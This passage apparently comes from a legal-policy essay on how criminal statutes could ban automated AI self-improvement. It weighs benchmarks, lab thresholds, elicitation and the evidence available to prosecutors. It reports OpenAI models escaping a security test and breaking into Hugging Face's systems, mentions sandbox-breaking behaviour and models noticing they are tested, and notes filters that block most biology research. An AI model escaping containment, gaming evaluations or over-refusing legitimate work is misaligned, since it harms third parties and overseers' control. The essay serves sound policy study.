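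A laboratory could also divide its progress into small steps. Ten improvements of 1.05 each multiply to 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63, although no single step exceeds a limit of 1.10. Adding up the steps, as the 1976 treaty did for groups of explosions, would prevent this, but the total would also include ordinary progress. At a trend of threefold a year, an ordinary laboratory passes 1.10 in about a month without any automated research. A cumulative limit therefore has to apply only to progress beyond the trend, or it becomes a ban on progress in general. Lawyers would also argue about which steps belong together, since AI research has no equivalent of the treaty's five seconds and 40 kilometres.

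Finally, a company can arrange for the improvement to happen at another company. One firm runs the agent and sells a list of promising changes, and another firm's engineers test them and train the better model. The first firm has no improved model to measure, and the second has not used an AI system in its research. Clause O still covers the first firm, because it caused an AI system's activity that raised capability, no matter where the gain occurred. But the prosecutor needs the second firm's records, which may be in another country, and must trace the improvement through everyone who contributed to it. If the first firm publishes the list, the gain may appear at a hundred companies.

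A legislature could deal with planned transfers by treating companies under common control as one and by holding both parties to a transfer contract responsible. Punishing a firm for what strangers did with its published work would be harder to justify.

### Results nobody could foresee

Two laboratories with similar models might run the same agent with the same instructions and get gains of 1.08 and 1.12. Under a limit of 1.10, only the second has broken the law. Luck often matters in this way in criminal law, which, for example, punishes a dangerous driver who kills somebody more severely than one who hits a fence. But both drivers did something wrong, whereas a laboratory that runs an approved agent on a routine task may have had no reason to expect a gain above the limit.

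The risk is greatest when a method works better at larger scale. A student's agent might find a change that makes a small model 5 percent more efficient. The student publishes it, and a company later finds a 60 percent gain on a model ten thousand times larger. The student's own experiment stayed within the limit, and the student could not have afforded to run the larger one. Yet on a literal reading of clause O, the student caused an AI system to carry out activity that raised capability by more than 10 percent.

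The Model Penal Code would probably protect the student even if the legislature chose strict liability. When an offence of absolute liability requires a particular result, the Code treats the defendant as having caused it only if it was a "probable consequence" of the conduct. For offences that require recklessness or negligence, the result must generally be within the risk that the defendant ignored or should have noticed, or at least not too remote or accidental to have a just bearing on guilt. A state that follows the Code would therefore read something like a foreseeability test into clause O, but other jurisdictions might not.

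American courts have accepted harsher rules where the penalties were small. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain because of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure it was done. His fines totaled $250. The Court also accepted that an executive could defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

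A legislature could follow the same pattern by punishing an unexpected gain with only a modest fine and requiring the laboratory to report the gain and stop using the method. Only people who expected the gain, or who learned of it and carried on, would face prison. Staff who were surprised by a gain and stopped using the method would not, so their laboratory would have less reason to hide what its agent had found.

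## What must be proved when the ban turns on what a system can do?

Under clause C, a prosecutor must prove that an AI system can do AI research at the stated level and that the defendant developed, held or ran it. The prosecutor does not have to prove the defendant's purpose or show that any model improved. The authorities could therefore step in before an agent finds a better training method, and a laboratory could not avoid the ban by relabelling its research as safety work.

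Testers have to set a system tasks, count its successes and infer how it would do on other tasks, because nobody can determine its ability by inspecting its code. The result depends on which tasks they choose, which people they compare the system with and how hard they try to get its best performance.

### How testers measure research ability

Whether a ban on systems that "match human experts" covers an AI agent can depend on how much time the agent and the experts are given. METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended research tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster or using small experiments to choose the settings for a large training run. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means a result as good as a strong reference solution. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours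 each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the best agent.

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code. A language model graded the work against 8,316 small requirements. The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41 percent after 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's o1.

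Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, and a test can become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human benchmark in Anthropic's speed test by so much that passing it no longer shows how close a model is to replacing a researcher.

METR's time horizon is easier to turn into a legal limit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve:

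P(success) = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, σ is again the S-shaped curve, β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. A ban on systems that succeed on half of all eight-hour tasks therefore covers systems with an *h* of at least eight hours, even if they finish the tasks in minutes. The ban would be far more lenient if it applied only at 80 percent success. In METR's original study, the horizon for 80 percent success was roughly a fifth of *h*, so an agent would need an *h* of about 40 hours to fall under the ban on eight-hour tasks.

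In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's method can therefore show that a system exceeds an eight-hour limit but not a one-month limit. Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. In a small comparison, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes, so the statute would have to specify whose working time the limit refers to.

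OpenAI assessed its "automated research intern" on real work instead of a fixed set of tasks. It took jobs its researchers gave to agents between January and July 2026, grouped them by how long a person would need, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose, but the figures leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete. Most important for clause C, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose agents complete 70 of 100 tasks, but a person had to correct them in 40 of the 70. Their success rate is 70 percent with help and 30 percent without, so whether they exceed a 50 percent limit depends on whether tasks completed with help count.

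OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output. If a statute banned systems able to "do AI research", a court would have to decide how many of these phases a system must be able to carry out before the ban applied.

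Anthropic bases its verdicts on both tests and expert judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers, and METR's outside testing supported this. In November, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not reached its research threshold either, but called this assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed it under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had conceded that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

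Government testing may eventually replace some of these company assessments. According to MeriTalk, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require federal evaluators to test whether a model can do AI research autonomously, and would let them request company estimates of the work that nobody reviewed. But participation would be voluntary, and a developer who expected a bad result under clause C would have good reason to decline.

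### Thresholds the laboratories have already written

A drafter looking for a "stated level" could start with the laboratories' safety policies. The table gives the levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's levels may soon change, because the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

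| Level | What the system can do | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have an impact like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024 | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical, early indicator | Act as a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
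| OpenAI, Critical, late indicator | Cause a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same |
| Anthropic, automated research | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost | Log and analyse all critical AI development, strengthen security, report publicly |

These levels guide decisions inside one company, and most would work badly in a statute. OpenAI's High level compares its researchers with themselves in 2024, so a court trying another company would need to know how productive OpenAI's staff were that year. Its late indicator for Critical measures results and has the same problems as clause O. The early indicator does test ability, but it uses the word "superhuman", which *Preparedness Framework* does not define. AI systems already surpass people at some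 narrow research tasks, and a forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI should give a criterion if it means something beyond that. The post also points out that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although several tested its biological and cyber capabilities.

Anthropic defines "competitive cost" as within a factor of five, so a system that could do all the research at six times the salary bill would fall short of its threshold. A price cut could then take the same model over the threshold without changing what it can do. Anthropic's alternative test, a doubled pace of progress, doesn't depend on any particular model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold based on expected future models. Clause C would have had no existing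 system to ban on that basis.

Laboratories also revise their capability thresholds. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, preserved in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, set the threshold at fully automating the work of one "entry-level remote-only Researcher", or causing dramatic acceleration. Anthropic split these into two levels in March 2025, and the current policy refers to the entire research staff. If a legislature had copied the older wording, courts would now have to decide whether today's agents can replace a junior researcher, which is much less clear than whether they can replace an entire research staff. Anthropic also admits that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. A criminal statute could not leave this open as a company policy can, because it has to give people fair warning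 of what it prohibits.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led to a dispute over whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers a model that can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened" systems without human intervention. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Another view was that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving control over the core of an operating system.

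In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in its next model, Astra. It designated the model as Critical on 1 September, after gathering more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the ability as what the model can do "with the right tools and access". Between the announcement and the designation, Astra would have fallen under a law that banned systems whose developers could not rule out the ability, but not under one that required proof of it.

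OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a more precise yardstick. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of a text that actually came next, then over *N* pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

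Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and gives a precise number. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A perplexity limit would be a proxy for research ability, like a limit on training computation, and would probably miss most of what better tools add.

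### A system that passes 17 of 40 tasks

Suppose a statute bans any system that succeeds on at least half of a set of eight-hour research tasks. A regulator tests one system on 40 such tasks and it passes 17, or 42.5 percent. If legality depends only on this score, the system is legal.

But the 40 tasks are only a sample of the research the system might do. If they are independent and representative, a 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 29 to 58 percent. A system with a true success rate of 50 percent would pass 17 or fewer of the 40 tasks about 21 percent of the time.

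The regulator's engineers then give the system better tools, such as a program that lets it check its own results and try several approaches at once. It now passes 24 of the 40 tasks, or 60 percent. This score is above the limit, but its 95 percent interval runs from 45 to 74 percent and still includes the limit. If proof required the whole interval to fall on one side of the limit, neither side could prove its case, and the side with the burden of proof would lose.

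| Tasks passed, out of 40 | 95% interval | If the regulator must prove the system reaches 50% | If the laboratory must prove it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20% to 48% | Legal | Legal |
| 17 | 29% to 58% | Legal | Banned |
| 24 | 45% to 74% | Legal | Banned |
| 27 | 52% to 80% | Banned | Banned |

Any score from 14 to 26 is inconclusive. With 400 tasks, the same percentages would give intervals of 38 to 47 percent and 55 to 65 percent, which would be conclusive for each set of tools. But one human attempt at each of 400 eight-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, well over a year's work for one expert, and tasks are much less useful as tests once developers have seen them.

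The effect of the tools is clearer than whether the system is above or below the limit. Suppose that with the tools, the system still passes the original 17 tasks and also passes seven more. If the tools made no difference, seven changed results would all go in the same direction only about once in 64 times.

Whether the system is banned therefore depends on how much elicitation the statute requires. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a system's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Success on a test shows that the system can do the task, but failure may only reflect poor tools. On PaperBench, with the standard set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0 percent and o1 scored 13.2 percent. When the researchers changed the instructions and stopped agents from finishing early, o1 rose to 24.4 percent and Claude fell to 16.1 percent. Under a ban on systems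 that score above 20 percent, this change would have made Claude legal and o1 illegal.

Using the best result from many attempts would be unfair to the laboratory because it would tend to overstate the system's ability. If a system truly succeeds half the time and a regulator tests it on 40 tasks with each of 20 equally good sets of tools, its best score will be about 26, assuming the results are independent. Testers can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose the tools and another to measure the final score.

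### "Easily modified" and "readily restored"

The first summary of the Sanders and Casar bill covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. In the example, the system arguably does not exhibit them at 17 passes. But if somebody can add the better tools in an afternoon, the system can easily be modified, so the score of 24 is the one that counts. If the improvement took six months of retraining, the laboratory would have a good argument for using the lower score.

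American firearms law has used a similar phrase for decades. Under 26 U.S.C. 5845(b), a machine gun is a weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger", so a disabled weapon can still qualify. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), an appeals court applied the phrase to a weapon that would take about eight hours to restore in a properly equipped machine shop. In a 2006 case about an M14-type rifle, another appeals court considered factors including time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts and expense.

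These factors transfer fairly well to AI. A court could consider how many days the modification takes, whether the tools are public and how much computing it needs. A strict reading would cover many models, because improving a finished model is often cheap. A 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and others found that most such improvements raised performance on the relevant benchmarks as much as using more than five times the training computation would. It also found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

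"Modified" includes abilities that a model has never shown, whereas a gun can only be "restored" to something it did before. A model with a blocked ability is closer to the disabled gun. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable for cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic blocked AI research in the same way, it could presumably restore the ability by removing the block, but its customers could not. The statute would therefore have to specify who must be able to make the modification easily. It could also set a budget, for example by covering any system that a competent team with full access could raise above the limit within 30 days, for less than 1 percent of its training cost.

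Without such numbers, the phrase might be too vague for a criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to guess both how to estimate the risk posed by a crime and how much risk was enough. A ban on systems that somebody could "easily" modify to match humans in a "broad range" of tasks raises similar questions.

The possessor's state of mind also matters. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle altered to fire automatically, and he said he didn't know it could. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun, partly because many Americans own guns lawfully and the penalty was up to ten years in prison. Millions of people lawfully use AI models, so a court might read the same requirement into clause C. Without it, a customer could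 unknowingly become a criminal when someone else released better tools.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that bump stocks, attachments that help a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, do not count as machine guns. The government had classified them as machine guns after a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017. The Court reasoned that the trigger still has to reset before every shot and the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward, so the weapon doesn't fire automatically by a single function of the trigger. The statute defines a machine gun by its mechanism, and a bump stock achieves nearly the same rate of fire by a different one.

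A ban on AI that improves itself "without human input" would have the same weakness. A developer could avoid it by having an employee approve each experiment with a click. Like the shooter's forward pressure, the clicks would be a real human contribution but would hardly slow the process down. A limit on how much research a system can complete in a week would be harder to avoid in this way than a rule that describes how the system works.

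### How missile controls define ability

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments announced in 1987, are expected to refuse almost all exports of complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. That payload is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, but the rule applies even if the buyer promises to use the rocket for something else.

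The regime's definitions also deal with problems like elicitation. Exporting governments must consider that a missile can trade range for payload. A missile advertised as carrying 400 kilograms over 400 kilometres is therefore covered if it could carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The definition of range assumes a full load of fuel and ignores operational restrictions and the limits of data links, so a manufacturer cannot escape the rule with software that stops a missile at 290 kilometres. An AI statute could similarly measure research ability with the best available tools and a generous computing budget, ignoring any restrictions the developer has added.

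The analogy is limited because engineers can estimate a rocket's range from its fuel, weight and engine, but no comparable formula predicts how well an AI system will do research. The regime is also a voluntary arrangement about exports, so governments can refuse a doubtful sale without having to convince a jury.

### Models already on sale

The central objection to clause C is that research skill is hard to separate from general skill at coding and reasoning. Most AI research consists of writing programs, running experiments and interpreting the results. According to Anthropic, early versions of Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The abilities that make such a model useful to a bank or a mathematician also make it useful for improving AI. Fable 5.2 is available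 to all users. A ban on systems that pass half of METR's eight-hour tasks would almost certainly cover models that customers use now.

Missile controls have the same problem with space rockets. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually carry a warhead to another continent, so the controls cover space rockets too. Member countries accept that this also restricts peaceful trade, but relatively few customers buy space rockets, whereas a ban on capable coding models would affect much of the software industry.

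The two kinds of skill are not identical, however. Anthropic found that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement, and OpenAI's agents did little high-level planning. A ban that tested for research judgement might therefore not cover today's coding assistants. But it may take months to find out whether a line of research was a promising choice, and experts often disagree even then.

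A drafter could instead set a higher threshold, such as Anthropic's, which is the ability to replace an entire research staff. Current products would remain legal, and if Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 is right, the ban would probably cover nothing yet. Enforcement would also have to wait until a very powerful system exists, and by then the developer may already have used it to build the next one. The capability would be harder to measure too, because nobody can run 40 independent trials of replacing a company's staff.

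Licensing is an option between banning a system and leaving it alone. Developers of systems above a moderate level would need permission and would have to accept conditions, such as outside monitoring or limits on internal use. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test frontier models, and regulators to have the power to block both commercial releases and internal training. With the inconclusive score of 17 out of 40, a prosecutor would probably lose, but a licensing authority could require more tests or a safety margin. Models already in use could stay in use under a provisional licence. Congress did something similar in 1986, when it banned private possession of new machine guns but let owners keep those they already held lawfully. The comparison fails for models whose weights anyone can download,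 because people can copy them without limit and no company controls how they are used.

The narrowest alternative is to let people hold the system and ban only its use for capability research. Anthropic is trying a temporary version of this rule. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research aimed at building more powerful ones, although safety research may continue, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. Ordinary customers would hardly notice such a rule. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the system was doing as well as what it can do, and the exception for safety research would revive the disputes about purpose that clause C was meant to avoid. Providers could help by filtering requests, but a filter for AI research would have to distinguish a student's homework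 from a laboratory's work on a new training method. It would probably block legitimate work too, as Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Staying under the limit

Any numerical limit encourages developers to build to just below it. Russia's export version of the Iskander missile has an advertised range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, slightly under both missile-control limits, while the Russian army's own version flies much further. A laboratory could similarly stop training a model when it passes 19 of 40 tasks. The interval is wide enough that the model's true success rate might be well above half. A drafter could respond by setting a lower warning level, say 14 of 40, above which the developer must pay for a larger test.

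Laboratories could also test badly and underestimate what a system can do. Clause C gives a developer little reason to look for better testing tools, because better elicitation brings the system closer to the limit. Even a well-meaning company can fall short. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. According to Help Net Security, the outputs of both 5.2 models mentioned a possible test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic considers their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. OpenAI's framework allows for unreliable results by using a conservative upper bound in place of the score. A statute could do the same, and could let testers whom the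 developer does not pay choose the tools.

The hardest evasion to prevent is distributing the model and its tools separately. One company could sell a model that passes 17 of the 40 tasks, and another could give away the software that raises its score to 24. Neither product reaches the limit alone. Machine-gun law addresses a similar evasion by defining a machine gun to include any combination of parts from which one can be assembled, if one person possesses or controls them all. Applied to AI, this rule would make the customer who downloads both products the offender, and the two companies might escape liability unless the law also prohibited helping customers combine them.

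It could also cover far too many customers. Karpathy's autoresearch is a short public program, and anyone with access to a good coding model can run it. The Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992). The company sold a pistol with a kit that could turn it into either a lawful long rifle or a short-barrelled rifle, which the law restricts. The Court ruled for the company because the parts had a lawful use together and the buyer hadn't assembled the restricted weapon. By that reasoning, someone with a general coding model and general tools would break the law only after connecting them into a system that reaches the limit. The regulator would then have to find out what the person had built.

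## What evidence could an inspector or prosecutor obtain?

Most of the evidence for a breach of clause P, O or C would be in the suspected laboratory's files. American prosecutors could get much of it. A grand jury can order a company to hand over its records, even if the records incriminate the company, because the privilege against self-incrimination protects only human beings. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison. In a civil lawsuit, such as the one California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 (according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), each side can also demand relevant documents from the other. None of these powers would help if nobody had written the evidence down.

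A foreign inspector has no such powers and sees only what the treaty and the host government allow. Outside evaluators, whom a laboratory invites to check its safety claims, see what their contract allows.

### Records that laboratories already keep

Research plans and internal messages are the best evidence under clause P because they show what people were trying to achieve. They can also show when somebody noticed a gain, which matters under clause O if the statute requires knowledge. Laboratories guard them closely. OpenAI's new outside assessors cannot read its staff's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Prosecutors usually cannot obtain confidential requests for legal advice. A foreign inspector might receive formal research plans but probably not the messages, which mix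 relevant evidence with trade secrets and gossip.

Code repositories record each change to a program, when it was made, and sometimes whether an agent made it. They are most useful under clause O, because engineers need these records to separate the agent's contribution from everyone else's. A laboratory can hardly work without a repository, but it could stop labelling the agents' contributions. Few governments would let a foreign inspector copy the code, since it contains the training method.

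Logs of agents' work can help to prove all three kinds of breach, because they contain the instructions (clause P), the changes each agent made (clause O) and how far it got without help (clause C). Anthropic already keeps such logs for security reasons. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An inspector could not read that many decisions one by one.

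Sampling makes the task manageable. If a forbidden project accounted for one decision in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 decisions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the project. This works only if the logs are complete and the inspector can recognise the project from a single decision. A laboratory could defeat sampling by running the project on another platform or, if no investigation was expected, by deleting logs after a few days.

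Records of computing use show how large a project was, which helps to test whether its stated purpose fits its scale. Anthropic reported that in one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12 percent counting only research driven by AI. The company warns that computing is an imperfect measure, because some safety research takes a lot of time but few chips. The weakness for a prosecutor is that these records depend on how staff label their computing jobs. They are still the most realistic source for a foreign inspector, because most proposed treaties would monitor the chips anyway.

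### Test results and unreleased models

METR has come closest to collecting the evidence that clause O requires. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including computing figures and test results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

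Suppose a version of clause O prohibited AI systems from raising a laboratory's pace of progress by more than 70 percent. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI has added 80 percent of the original pace, which exceeds the limit. But without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the original, and measured against that, the rise is only 67 percent, which is within the limit. The verdict therefore depends on which baseline the court uses, even if everyone accepts METR's central estimates. At the low end of METR's range, the laboratory would be well within the limit on either baseline.

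The result also depends on access to unreleased models, which an inspector who tested only public products would miss. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave the acceleration as 1.7 times. METR's figure on the same benchmark index was higher, at 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

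METR saw evidence that the public mostly has not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic's August risk report also has a public and a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning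 threshold. If a statute prohibited a twofold acceleration, the sentence quoted from the private version would be more useful to a prosecutor than any benchmark score, because it shows that the company knew of the risk, which is a large part of proving recklessness.

Under clause C, the equivalent evidence comes from direct access to the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is not enough, since some of the worst risks may arise while the developer uses it internally. Automated research is an internal use, so the argument also applies to a ban on it. A state could let foreign inspectors test a model through a secure connection without giving them a copy. But inspectors can test only the models they know about, and a laboratory could give them poor tools.

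### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can testify about things that no log records, such as an instruction given in a corridor, or whether the person who approved each experiment ever read the results. They are therefore valuable witnesses under clause P, and under any ban on self-improvement "without human input". They are much less reliable on the size of a gain. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees for its coarse questions and their framing.

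An inspector's notes of an interview with an employee are usually not enough in a criminal trial. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), American prosecutors generally cannot use a witness's statements to investigators unless the defence has had a chance to question the witness. The employee would therefore have to testify against their employer, and perhaps against friends.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an inspector would find it harder to get candid answers from staff who believe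 that talking to outside evaluators gets people fired. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers when they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but not when they talk to a private evaluator.

| Evidence | Clause it helps most | How a laboratory can withhold or avoid it | Prospects for a foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research plans and messages | P | Give instructions orally; involve lawyers | Formal plans perhaps, messages hardly |
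| Code repositories | O | Stop labelling agents' changes | Poor, because they contain the training method |
| Logs of agents' work | P, O and C | Delete them early; use an unlogged platform | Samples, with secrets removed |
| Records of computing use | P, by showing scale | Mislabel jobs; rent chips elsewhere | Good, if the treaty monitors chips |
| Before-and-after tests | O | Test late or not at all | Scores perhaps, methods hardly |
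| Direct access to a model | C | Hide the model; supply poor tools | Fair, for models the host declares |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | P, and knowledge under O or C | Restrict who may talk; dismiss those who do | Poor without private interviews; otherwise defectors |

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). The levels that matter most are AL3 and AL4, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Karpathy's experiment would probably count as AL4, since he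 set the goal and the agent did the rest.

In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models do the rating, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Even a modest bias would matter. Suppose 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the rater wrongly promotes one AL3 task in ten to AL4 and makes no other mistakes. If the true share at AL4 is *t*, the reported share is *t* + 0.1 × (0.9 − *t*). When the reported share is 26 percent, the true share is only about 19 percent. The rise since February would still be large, but under a statutory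 limit of 20 percent, the rater's error would make a compliant company appear to be in violation.

The index would prove little under clause P, because research and development includes safety work as well as attempts to build a more capable model, though the instruction behind an individual AL4 task could show that task's purpose.

Under clause O, the index doesn't show that any model improved. A share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. For example, suppose an index counts tasks. In February, staff lead 99 tasks and Claude leads one. In August, staff still lead 99, but Claude leads 35, most of them minor experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Claude's share has risen from 1 percent to 26 percent (35 of 134), but the laboratory may have gained very little.

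The index is most useful under clause C. A task at AL4 is a real example of a system doing most of a piece of research, and the company could hardly deny that its system has an ability it uses every day. But 26 percent is a share of work, not a success rate, so it wouldn't show whether the system passes half of all eight-hour tasks. If the statute banned only systems that do research without human input, the defence would probably cite the index, because Anthropic rated nothing at AL5. A laboratory could also lower its score by having employees nominally direct agents more closely, which would reclassify AL4 work as AL3.

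The share of code that AI writes is an even less direct measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code at over 80 percent in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed, and in April 2025 he put the share at well over 30 percent. Google's figures are much older than Anthropic's and cover the whole company, including code for maps and email. Neither company's figure shows who chose the experiment or whether it worked. Claude's share of the code can be 80 percent while it leads only 26 percent of the work, because it can write most of the code for a project that people direct at every step.

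Faster coding doesn't speed up research to the same extent either, because the other steps still take time. At Anthropic, reviewing code has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it.

### Access that laboratories and drafters have promised

The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies heavily on people as sources of evidence. Under its Article IX, each state's enforcement agency would stay in contact with researchers working close to the forbidden topics and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The ISIA, the treaty's international agency, would develop verification methods. These could include interviewing current researchers in neighbouring fields and former researchers on restricted topics, tracking the former researchers' jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. These methods are optional,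 but states must assist with any the agency adopts.

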